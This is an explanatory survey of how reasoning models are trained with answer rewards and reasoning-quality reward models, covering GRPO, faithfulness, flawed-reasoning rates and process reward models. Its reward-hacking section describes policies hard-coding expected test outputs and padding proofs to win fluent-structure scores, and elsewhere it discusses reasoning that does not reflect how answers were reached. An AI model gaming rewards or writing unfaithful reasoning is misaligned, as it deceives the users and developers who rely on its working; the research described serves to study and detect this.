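# Reward models that score reasoning quality, and how their scores can diverge from correct answers

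## What is rewarded when a model is trained to reason

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often called a chain of thought, before it answers. The working can run from a few lines to tens of thousands of tokens. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable. The score is called the reward, and most developers base it on the final answer alone. Some methods add a second reward for the quality of the working, usually from a separate model that reads it. Researchers study when this second reward helps and what happens when it conflicts with the answer check.

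Researchers call the model in training the policy. A response is one output sampled from the policy, and contains reasoning text and a final answer.

### The answer reward and the group

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a model of that name, describes a simple basic set-up. DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, without advising it how to reason. Two equally weighted rules then scored each response. One checked the answer, by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or by running a program against test cases. The other checked the tags. A reward that depends only on the final answer is an answer reward (many papers say "outcome reward"), and in its simplest form it is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI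 models* explains, the hope is that the model will also learn the intermediate steps through trial and reward. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, this training raised the score of the first version of the model from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A reward of 1 means little until one knows how hard the question was. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, settles this by comparison. For each question the policy writes several responses, the group, and the method measures each reward against the others in the group. The result is the response's advantage:

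$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $G$ is the number of responses in the group, and std is the standard deviation. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Other terms in the training objective limit how far a single update can move the policy and penalise drift from a reference copy. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needed a second network about as large as the policy to estimate the expected reward, and GRPO uses the group's mean instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often sample far more responses per question than older methods did, because a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the rest of its group. *DeepSeekMath*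 used 64 and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16.

Four are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a timetable lists a train as departing at 14:00 and arriving at 16:30, and the question is how many minutes the journey takes.

| Response | Reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | From 14:00 to 16:30 is 2 hours 30 minutes. 120 + 30 = 150. | 150 | 1 | +1 |
| B | Two hours is 100 minutes and half an hour is 50. 100 + 50 = 150. | 150 | 1 | +1 |
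| C | 1630 − 1400 = 230. | 230 | 0 | −1 |
| D | From 14:00 to 16:00 is 2 hours, so 120. | 120 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so each right response receives (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1. If only A had been right, the mean would have been 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. A would have received about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58, so a right response is reinforced more strongly when right responses are rare. If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to the update.

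Response B contains two errors that cancel, and it earns the same reward as A. Every token within a response also gets the same credit. The only reward arrives at the end, so the reward still to come is the same at every token, and the group mean subtracted from it is also one number for the whole response. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves this. According to the paper, GRPO's training signal separates good responses from bad ones but does not identify which tokens made a response good. If a single step in the middle was responsible, training reinforces the preamble and the filler just as strongly. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) attributes the problem to sparse rewards, since an answer reward is zero at every token but the last.

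This does less damage than one might expect. Filler that appears equally often in right and wrong responses is pushed in both directions, and over many groups these pushes roughly cancel. A step that raises the chance of a right answer appears more often in right responses. The credit is therefore noisy and learning is slower, but on average the training signal favours right answers. It cannot correct a flaw that doesn't make the answer wrong. B's arithmetic about hours would probably disappear, because it gives wrong results on most other questions, but a missing justification or a lucky guess between two options may persist much longer.

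### Why reward the reasoning as well

A reasoning reward scores the quality of the reasoning text, either step by step or as a whole. The first reason to use one is that it may help the model learn better. *DeepSeekMath* tried a version that scores each step, normalises those scores across the group, and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. *DRACO* (2026), a more recent example, trains models that carry out long tasks by writing code over many turns. A grader uses a rubric to score each step's quality from 0 to 1, and the step's advantage depends on that score. On the train question, such a scheme could give "two hours is 100 minutes" less credit than a sound step, while plain GRPO gives both the same credit.

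The other hope is for explanations people can trust. Users read the reasoning to decide whether to believe an answer, and developers read it to look for misbehaviour. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether rewarding correct answers produces reasoning suited to these uses. In their main experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 puzzle-like tasks. They cut its reasoning short at successive points to see how early the model already favoured its eventual answer. They also gave the reasoning, with the answer removed, to a second model and checked whether it reached the same answer with and without seeing the question.

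Training improved accuracy, but on 19 of the 40 tasks the answer became less dependent on the reasoning, and on 17 the reasoning became less sufficient for the second model. Where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. The models were small and some of the tasks evidently did not need written reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about how a frontier model would handle a hard proof. But it does show that rewarding right answers is not enough by itself to make the reasoning matter.

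### Valid, faithful, grounded or merely plausible

"Good reasoning" is an ambiguous target, and papers often run four properties together. The train question can separate them with some extra stipulations. Somebody has pencilled "150" beside the timetable, and the policy's answer came from that number and nothing else. It is also true that the line is 200 km long and that the train averages 80 km/h, though the timetable mentions neither. The policy could write any of these before answering 150:

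1. "14:00 to 16:30 is 2 hours 30 minutes, which is 150 minutes."
2. "There is a 150 pencilled next to the timetable, so the answer is 150."
3. "The line is 200 km long and the train averages 80 km/h. 200 ÷ 80 is 2.5 hours, or 150 minutes."
4. "Trains on a route like this usually need a little over two hours, and with normal stops that comes to 150 minutes."

| Version | Valid | Faithful | Grounded | Plausible |
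|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no | yes |

Reasoning is valid if its steps are correct and support the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) applies this definition by prompting a judge model to look for logical errors, conceptual errors and missing steps "even if the final answer is correct". The reasoning in Version 2 is invalid because a pencil mark doesn't support the conclusion that a journey lasts 150 minutes, while the earlier Response B is invalid because it contains an arithmetic error.

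Reasoning is grounded if a given source text supports its statements. The source here is the timetable page, including the pencil mark, so version 2 is grounded but version 3 is not, even though everything in version 3 is true. Grounding matters most when a model is supposed to answer from documents. Confusingly, some papers also call this property faithfulness.

In the stricter sense, reasoning is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness also differs from validity. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition in which the researcher Camburu warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for the task, since a model may reach the same conclusion in another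 way. Version 1 is an example, because its argument is good but played no part in producing the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg give a higher-stakes example, in which a judge sees a system's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that reads well but does not describe how the system reached the prediction. They suggest this may be the worst case. They also argue that people's ratings of explanations measure plausibility and cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask for measures that reflect this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that nobody can watch a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions. The pencilled 150 was stipulated, but with a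 real model that fact is the hard part to establish.

An ordinary reasoning reward can therefore at best favour validity and grounding, while a weak one favours plausibility. A scorer that reads only the question and the response can check version 1's arithmetic and compare its times with the timetable. It cannot tell whether the policy that wrote version 1 did the sum or copied the number, because the text is the same either way. A scorer that looks for valid argument would also mark down version 2, the only faithful one of the four.

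### Reward hacking, and why DeepSeek-R1 kept to rules

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces it to Goodhart's law, the observation that an imperfect measure becomes unreliable when it is strongly optimised. If a scorer rewards fluency, training will produce more of version 4. Policies can also hack rule-based rewards, for instance by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected outputs. Pan and colleagues describe a further weakness of learned scorers. A learned scorer is trained on a finite set of examples, and as the policy changes, its texts become less like those examples, so the scorer must extrapolate.

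This worry shaped DeepSeek's design in January 2025. For reasoning tasks, the company used no neural reward models to score either answers or steps. It reported that such models are susceptible to hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes computing power and complicates the training pipeline. It also suspected that reasoning patterns defined by humans would narrow the policy's search. In an appendix on failed attempts, DeepSeek explained its case against scoring steps. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step. It is also hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. DeepSeek added that using a model to score steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

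*DeepSeek-R1* does not give enough evidence to show that using a model to score reasoning steps "inevitably" leads to reward hacking. The example it plots involves a reward model for helpfulness, where the reward rose while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. For hacking of step scorers, it cites earlier research. It also acknowledges that step scorers are good at ranking finished responses and guiding a search, and that its own failures do not prove the approach unworkable.

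The recipe was nevertheless influential. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes a researcher's view that almost all reinforcement learning on language models in 2025 up to that point might have drawn on it in some way. But rewarding correct answers requires answers that a rule can check, and a mathematical proof has no such answer because the whole text must be judged. DeepSeek returned to a learned scorer in November 2025. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a language model trained to verify proofs, a second layer of checking to catch errors that the verifier has invented, and a proof-writing model trained to maximise the quality of its proofs. It calls the verifier "faithful", apparently in a sense closer to "grounded". *DRACO* relies on a learned scorer even more heavily, because its rubric determines both the reward for the whole run and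 how that reward is divided among the steps.

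## How often good reasoning and right answers come apart

A reasoning reward is worth adding only if it disagrees with the answer reward fairly often and is usually right when it does. Reasoning can be valid or invalid and an answer can be right or wrong, which makes four combinations. The train question, whose answer is 150 minutes, can illustrate all of them:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
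| **Valid reasoning** | 2 hours 30 minutes is 120 + 30 = 150. Answer: 150 | 2 hours 30 minutes is 120 + 30 = 150. Answer: 105 |
| **Invalid reasoning** | Two hours is 100 minutes and half an hour is 50. Answer: 150 | 1630 − 1400 = 230. Answer: 230 |

Valid reasoning with a wrong answer should be rare, because it requires either a slip between the working and the final answer, as here, or a mistake in the answer key. The bigger worry is invalid reasoning with a right answer, as in the earlier Response B.

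In *SophiaVL-R1*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a model on questions with images and had a second model score its reasoning from 0 to 1. One question shows a parallelogram, asks for y, and offers the options 3, 6, 10 and 13. A response mistook the side length 3y − 8 for an angle, set it equal to 59 and got y = 22.33. It then chose 6, the correct answer, because it wrongly judged 6 to be the closest option (13 is closer). Another response set opposite sides equal, 3y − 8 = 10, and derived y = 6. Both responses earn the same answer reward, but the first scored 0.2 for reasoning and the second 0.9.

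The scorer did worse on a word problem about a restaurant bill, giving 0.7 to a response with a plain arithmetic error and a wrong answer, and less to a correct response. So when the two rewards conflict, good reasoning may have led to a wrong answer, bad reasoning may have led to a right one, or the scorer may have made a mistake.

### Two ways to earn an answer reward

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, split the expected answer reward according to where it comes from. Let *a* be the probability that the policy's reasoning is valid, and let *e* be the probability that invalid reasoning reaches the right answer anyway. Assume that valid reasoning always does. Then

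$$\mathbb{E}[r] = a \cdot 1 + (1-a) \cdot e = a + e(1-a)$$

Suppose half of all responses have valid reasoning (*a* = 0.5), and responses with invalid reasoning reach the right answer 20% of the time (*e* = 0.2). Out of 100 responses, 50 have valid reasoning and the right answer, and another 10 have invalid reasoning but are right by luck. The expected reward is 0.6, and one in six right answers comes from invalid reasoning.

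The policy can now improve its reward by reasoning validly more often or by making its invalid reasoning luckier:

| | *a* | *e* | Expected reward | Flawed share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 17% |
| More valid reasoning | 0.625 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 11% |
| Luckier invalid reasoning | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 29% |

Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the last two rows. The value of *e* depends on the question, though Ye and colleagues treat it as small. Blind guessing gives 0.25 with four options, 0.5 with two, and 0.001 on AIME, where every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning also depends on *a*. If 95% of the reasoning is valid and *e* = 0.2, that share is only about 1%.

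### Rates in mathematics

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports an early manual check of correct answers from a 62-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition math problems. About 8% of these answers had incomplete or incorrect reasoning. The rate was 30% at the hardest level and under 5% at the easiest.

Ye and colleagues found a higher rate in a smaller model. They drew 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, before training it further, and asked Anthropic's Claude to judge the reasoning. Claude found flaws in 26.28% of the responses with correct answers. In one example, the model had to work out how many weighings it takes to find a counterfeit among coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. It began by weighing the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins, which would not balance even if every coin were genuine,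 but still reached the correct answer, 2.

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) categorizes such flaws. Four annotators examined right answers from a 4-billion-parameter model that had been rewarded only for correct answers. The most common flaw, with 34 cases, was an operation whose preconditions the model hadn't checked, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0. In 22 cases, a bad method gave the right result by coincidence, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Another 21 were "Miracle Steps", where the right result suddenly appears after working that does not lead to it.

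These flaws differ in seriousness. A teacher might take off one mark for the division by *x*, whereas a Miracle Step suggests that the answer came from somewhere other than the working. To test this, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 leading candidates. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other flaws. They consider memorised answers a likely contributor. The evidence is suggestive at most, because 64 candidates is a lot of guesses and the rate was already high for problems with other flaws. But it indicates that *e* can be well above the rate of blind guessing, even when the answer could be almost anything.

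Stronger models also attempted 32 questions for which all of the small model's correct answers had come with flawed reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in four of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the questions were chosen this way, these rates can't be used as estimates for ordinary questions, but they show that the problem wasn't confined to small models.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, report a result that seems to contradict all this. On MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, the correctness of the answer almost always matched the correctness of the reasoning in every model they tested. The two often differed, however, when models had to decide which of two responses to a user was better and explain why. Right verdicts came with flawed critiques 26.1% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude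 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a specialised 7-billion-parameter judge. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. A mathematical answer is hard to guess, but a random choice between two responses is right half the time.

That probably explains the verdicts, but it can't fully explain the mathematics. AIME answers are hard to guess too, and Mang and colleagues drew some of their flawed solutions from AIME. MATH-500 is also easy for recent models, so *a* is close to 1 and there is little invalid reasoning that could reach a right answer by luck. The two tasks also had different standards, since a critique could count as flawed for being true but trivial.

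### Shortcuts on hard science questions

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found that solutions to harder problems more often replaced the derivation a question is meant to test with numerical search, enumeration or guessing. A panel of language models flagged such shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Those percentages include wrong answers. Among right answers to the harder problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest flagged share, at 8.2%. The share was 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference.

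A shortcut is not always invalid reasoning. One of Ren and colleagues' examples asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until a product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the question called for number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the matching product proves the answer. A reasoning reward that punished this solution would be penalising valid reasoning for its method. By contrast, recalling a chemical compound and checking that it fits some of the data is invalid, since other compounds might fit as well. The 37.4% therefore includes both unsupported answers and supported ones reached by an unwanted method.

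Ren and colleagues also told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and let them give up when they had no rigorous solution. As the instructions became stricter, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3% and the models gave up on 22.5% of questions. The proportion of answers that were both right and free of shortcuts fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so the models mostly could not replace their shortcuts with rigorous solutions.

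### High scores for wrong answers, low scores for right ones

Scorers can also rate wrong responses too highly. In *H2R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on multi-part mathematics problems while a language model rated its reasoning from 1 to 5. In one version, wrong responses could still earn credit for their reasoning, and 34.2% of them scored 3 or more.

The one-third figure is the rate at which two verdicts on the same proof conflicted, and it doesn't show that a third of the failures were nearly right. The questions typically ask for a proof of a stated claim, so there is no separate answer to compare with a key, and a language model judged correctness as well as reasoning. Tu and colleagues suspect that the reasoning score responds to fluent structure, which a policy can imitate by copying the claim and padding it with invalid steps. Training in this version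 rewarded high scores directly, which may also have raised the figure. The data set is also small, with only 151 problems.

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) studied a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. They multiplied the step scores to get one score per response and plotted these separately for right and wrong answers. The scores separated the two groups reasonably well on MATH-500, less well on the olympiad problems in OlympiadBench, and least well on DAPO-MATH-17k, a large and difficult training set where many responses with right answers scored low.

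Some of these may be responses with correct answers but flawed reasoning, which the scorer detected. Others may score low only because the step scores are multiplied together. Ten steps that each score 0.95 give a product of 0.60, but thirty give 0.21, and hard problems usually take more steps. The plots don't separate these two effects. Either way, reasoning scores and answer correctness diverge on hard problems, where a policy has the most to learn.

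### The case for answer rewards alone

Perhaps none of this requires a reasoning reward. Wen, Liu and colleagues argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that GRPO with an answer reward already favours valid reasoning. They assume that valid reasoning reaches the right answer more often than invalid reasoning does, and that the group is large and contains both right and wrong answers. If valid reasoning is always right, as in the decomposition above, the average advantages are

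$$\text{valid: } \frac{(1-a)(1-e)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{invalid: } \frac{-a(1-e)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With *a* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.2, σ is about 0.49, so valid responses average +0.82 and invalid ones −0.82. Training should make valid reasoning more common.

The assumptions are mild and the algebra is correct, but the result applies only to the average over all invalid reasoning. A response with invalid reasoning and a correct answer still gets +0.82, the same as a valid one. The invalid average is negative only because the other four-fifths of invalid responses have wrong answers and get −1.22. If one particular shortcut works 80% of the time on this question, its average advantage is (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.49, or about +0.41, and training reinforces it.

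An answer reward generally strengthens any habit that succeeds more often than the policy's current average. As accuracy rises, unreliable shortcuts fall below that average and start to disappear, but reliable ones survive. These include correctly memorised answers, which always succeed on the questions they belong to. Wen and colleagues concede that training could reinforce biases from pretraining that happen to produce right answers.

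Experiments by Wen and colleagues partly support their argument. A common measure, pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts gets the right answer. Given enough attempts, a base model often catches up with its further-trained version. When Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if a judge model also accepted the reasoning, the trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the problems were released after the base model's training data ended. The benefit was less clear on two easier sets, and there was no improvement on a set with many physics problems.

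They also repeated the training themselves. The share of right answers backed by valid reasoning rose from the earliest steps, but on hard questions it rose more slowly than accuracy. After 180 steps, the policy was getting most of the easier training questions right nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. At that point, a reward based only on answers would likely provide little further training signal, because a group of responses whose answers are all right contributes nothing to the update.

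Ye and colleagues audited correct test responses after answer-only training and found flaws in 8% of them. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) reports that such training made the steps in solutions to school-level word problems more consistent with one another, but warns that this local consistency doesn't make a solution valid. Yu and colleagues saw a small model become more accurate at manipulating matrices while its reasoning shrank to vague plans. On geometry problems, the same training produced concrete calculations that another model could follow. Answer rewards seem to improve reasoning on tasks that are hard to do without it.

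### How far to trust a language model's verdict

Most of these figures depend on a language model's judgement of reasoning, and checks on that judgement have been limited. In the best check, Ren and colleagues asked experts with doctorates to label 300 solutions. Their panel of models agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time. It found 61.2% of the shortcuts the experts had identified and flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean. Only one expert labelled each solution, so some of the disagreement may come from errors by the experts.

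Ren and colleagues conclude that their rates are lower bounds, because the panel missed more than it wrongly flagged. That follows only where shortcuts are common. With those error rates, the panel would flag more solutions than actually used shortcuts wherever the true rate was below about 30%. It flagged only 2.2% of the easy solutions, so its false alarms must be much rarer there. Error rates from one set of problems evidently don't carry over to another.

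By the same arithmetic, the 26.28% figure looks uncertain. If Claude's audit had the panel's error rates, the true share of flawed responses would be about 21%. If it missed flaws at the same rate but wrongly flagged only 5% of sound responses, the true share would be about 38%. Ye and colleagues call the audit approximate and no replacement for careful human judgement.

Judges can be much more accurate when they have a reference to compare against. Wang and colleagues tested judges on 49 critiques they had labelled themselves. When asked directly whether a critique was sound, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time, while GPT-4o mini was right only 27% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Gemini's accuracy rose to 92% when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique.

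Judges also apply different standards. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also used human annotators, because models were poor at finding errors in steps. The annotators could ignore small mistakes that did not affect the answer, whereas Mang and colleagues counted such mistakes, and Ye and colleagues asked Claude about flaws of any size. These differences in strictness probably explain some of the spread between published rates.

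Comparisons between models or training conditions are more reliable than absolute rates. When Tu and colleagues substituted other judge models, the accuracy figures changed but the ranking of their training conditions stayed the same. Wen and colleagues had their judge read each solution several times, and the trained model kept its lead on AIME even when they accepted a solution only if the judge approved it on every reading. A comparison can still mislead if one model's errors are harder to spot, which may well be the case for a trained model that writes longer and tidier solutions.

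## How reward models for reasoning are built

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response the policy writes, and a large language model is often too slow and expensive to judge them all. Researchers therefore usually label a fixed set of reasoning texts once and train a smaller model, the scorer, to predict the labels. What the scorer learns depends on where the labels come from. Many are based on final answers, and a scorer trained on those partly learns to predict whether the answer is right. This helps when choosing between solutions to a question whose answer is unknown. During training, however, the answer check already provides this information, and a scorer that mostly repeats it will miss responses that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, which a reasoning reward should catch.

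### Two meanings of a step score

Process reward models (PRMs) usually score each step between 0 and 1. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that researchers use the term both for models that estimate whether a step is correct and for models that estimate the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, call the second kind a value model and argue that mixing up the two may make step scorers worse.

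Suppose a solution to the train question begins "Two hours is 100 minutes." The step is false, so it deserves a correctness score of 0. But a good model might correct the error later, so the chance of reaching 150 might still be 60%. On a very hard problem, a correct first step might leave only a 5% chance of success.

Scoring each step by how much it changes the chance of a correct final answer helps a policy learn faster, because it shows which steps helped and which did harm. When people need to rely on the explanation, it is better to score whether each step is correct.

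### Steps labelled by people

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on individual steps, using grade-school math problems. Both kinds of feedback reduced final-answer error to similar levels, and answer feedback needed fewer labels. But achieving low trace error, meaning few mistakes in the reasoning itself, required feedback on steps or something that approximated it.

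In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) repeated the comparison with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. People read solutions written by a version of GPT-4 and marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a poor suggestion that was technically valid. The resulting data set, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

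The scorer, also based on GPT-4, learned to predict the label after each step. Its training used labels only up to the first incorrect step. This convention is common because correctness becomes ambiguous after an error. If an earlier step wrongly converts two hours to 100 minutes, it is unclear whether "100 + 50 = 150" counts as a correct step.

Lightman and colleagues tested the step scorer on 500 problems from MATH. They sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem and selected the one it scored highest, which had the right answer 78.2% of the time. They also trained a second scorer to predict only whether a solution's final answer was right. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per problem, the step scorer's top choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the second scorer's.

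The two scorers were trained on different solutions, which could have affected the comparison. In a smaller experiment, the large step scorer labelled the same set of solutions for all the small models. Step labels again gave better results than whole-solution labels. Whole-solution labels from the large scorer also gave better results than labels from the answer check, which marks a solution as good if its answer is correct, even when its reasoning is flawed.

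These labels are mostly independent of the final answer. OpenAI's labelling screen displayed the reference answer next to the question, and the company picked solutions that had wrong answers but that its current scorer rated highly. Labellers who can see that an answer is wrong know there is a mistake to find, and they may look less hard when the answer is right. The main test counted only final answers, so the 78.2% does not measure how well the scorer detects bad reasoning behind a right answer.

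### Labels from finishing the solution

Human labels are expensive, so many researchers estimate them by computer. They cut a solution off after each step, have a model finish it several times, and count how often it reaches the right answer. In the notation of *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), the label for step *t* is

$$\hat{q}_t = \frac{K_t}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of completions and *K* is the number that succeed. This is often called Monte Carlo estimation. It needs nothing but questions with known answers, and it estimates the chance of success rather than the correctness of the step.

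Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, tried it with eight completions per step. Their "soft" label was the share that succeeded. Their "hard" label counted a step as correct if any of the eight did. Some arithmetic shows what can go wrong with the hard label:

- A false step from which the model recovers 20% of the time gets a "correct" label with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%.
- A correct step on a hard problem, from which the model succeeds 5% of the time, gets an "incorrect" label with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%.

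Soft labels avoid the cut-off but are noisy. If the true chance of success is one half, eight completions produce exactly four successes only 27% of the time. A scorer that treats the observed ratio as the true chance may learn this noise, so *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* recommends training on the count itself, as *K* successes out of *N* trials.

*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) still uses this method, applying it to models that write software tests. It judges most steps by comparing the success rates before and after the step. When people checked 450 of these labels, they corrected 46, or about 10%. That error rate is fairly low, but the checkers saw the existing labels, which probably made them more likely to agree than if they had labelled the steps from scratch.

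Zhang and colleagues compared three sources of labels by training a 7-billion-parameter scorer on each:

| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

ProcessBench is a test in which the scorer must find the first wrong step of a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a scorer cannot do well by accepting everything. Best-of-8 accuracy is the share of questions on which the scorer picks a solution with the right answer from eight candidates.

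The order reverses between the two columns. The differences are small on best-of-8, where a simple majority vote among the eight answers beat all three scorers at 66.2%, and much larger on ProcessBench. Some of the advantage of human labels could come from the data, because PRM800K contains different problems and solutions, but the judge-based and completion-based labels were for the same responses. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, the scorer trained on complet-based labels accepted only 54% of the sound solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels accepted 95%. This is consistent with completions often failing after correct steps on hard problems.

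Completion labels train a scorer partly to predict whether the final answer will be correct. At the last step, nothing is left to complete, so the label is the result of the answer check. Zhang and colleagues found that existing step scorers gave their lowest score in a solution to the final-answer step suspiciously often. These scorers also failed to penalise flawed solutions with correct answers. Best-of-8 doesn't detect that failure, so developers who relied on it could easily have mistaken a good answer predictor for a good judge of reasoning.

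One remedy is to discard doubtful labels. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the judge and the completions agreed on where the error was, about 40% of the total. A scorer trained on those did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the completion labels, and about as well as one trained on the judge's full set. In a larger experiment, hard and soft labels performed about equally before filtering, but hard labels were substantially better afterwards.

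Other methods train without step labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which derives step rewards from a scorer trained on outcome labels and keeps updating the scorer on the policy's new responses. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write out its thoughts, mark every step valid or invalid, and then predict whether the whole solution is correct. Only the last prediction earns a reward. This should teach the model to check the steps if doing so is the easiest way to predict the outcome. But if the model can solve the problem itself and compare answers, it can earn the reward even when its step labels are wrong.

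### Steps that shift the model's belief

Completions are also slow to generate. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, avoid most of that work by reading probabilities directly from a language model. They measure how much a step raises the probability of the right answer, then subtract the average change for several plausible wrong ones:

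$$r = \log\frac{p(A \mid q, s)}{p(A \mid q)} \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log\frac{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q, s)}{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q)}$$

Here *q* is the question, *s* is the step, *A* is the right answer and each *Ã* is one of *M* wrong answers. Suppose the step "14:00 to 16:30 is 2 hours 30 minutes" raises the model's probability for the right answer, 150, from 0.2 to 0.5. It also lowers the probability for one wrong answer, 230, from 0.10 to 0.05 and leaves that for another, 120, unchanged. The right answer's log-probability rises by log 2.5, or 0.92. The wrong answers' log-probabilities change by −0.69 and 0, an average of −0.35. The step's label is the difference, 0.92 + 0.35 = 1.27.

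Lee and colleagues used four wrong answers, sampled from the model where possible, and averaged over four wordings of the prompt. They rescaled the results to between 0 and 1 and trained a 4-billion-parameter scorer on 80,000 labelled solutions. Labelling a 10,000-solution subset this way took 84% less time than labelling it with completions and generated 98% fewer tokens.

The scorer averaged 34.6 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.7 for the team's own completion-based scorer. That baseline seems weak, since Zhang and colleagues' scorer reached 40.1 with a larger model and about ten times as much data. The scorer's lead was larger on PRMBench, at 58.8 to 38.8. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), PRMBench labels steps with specific types of error, which a language model inserted and people then verified.

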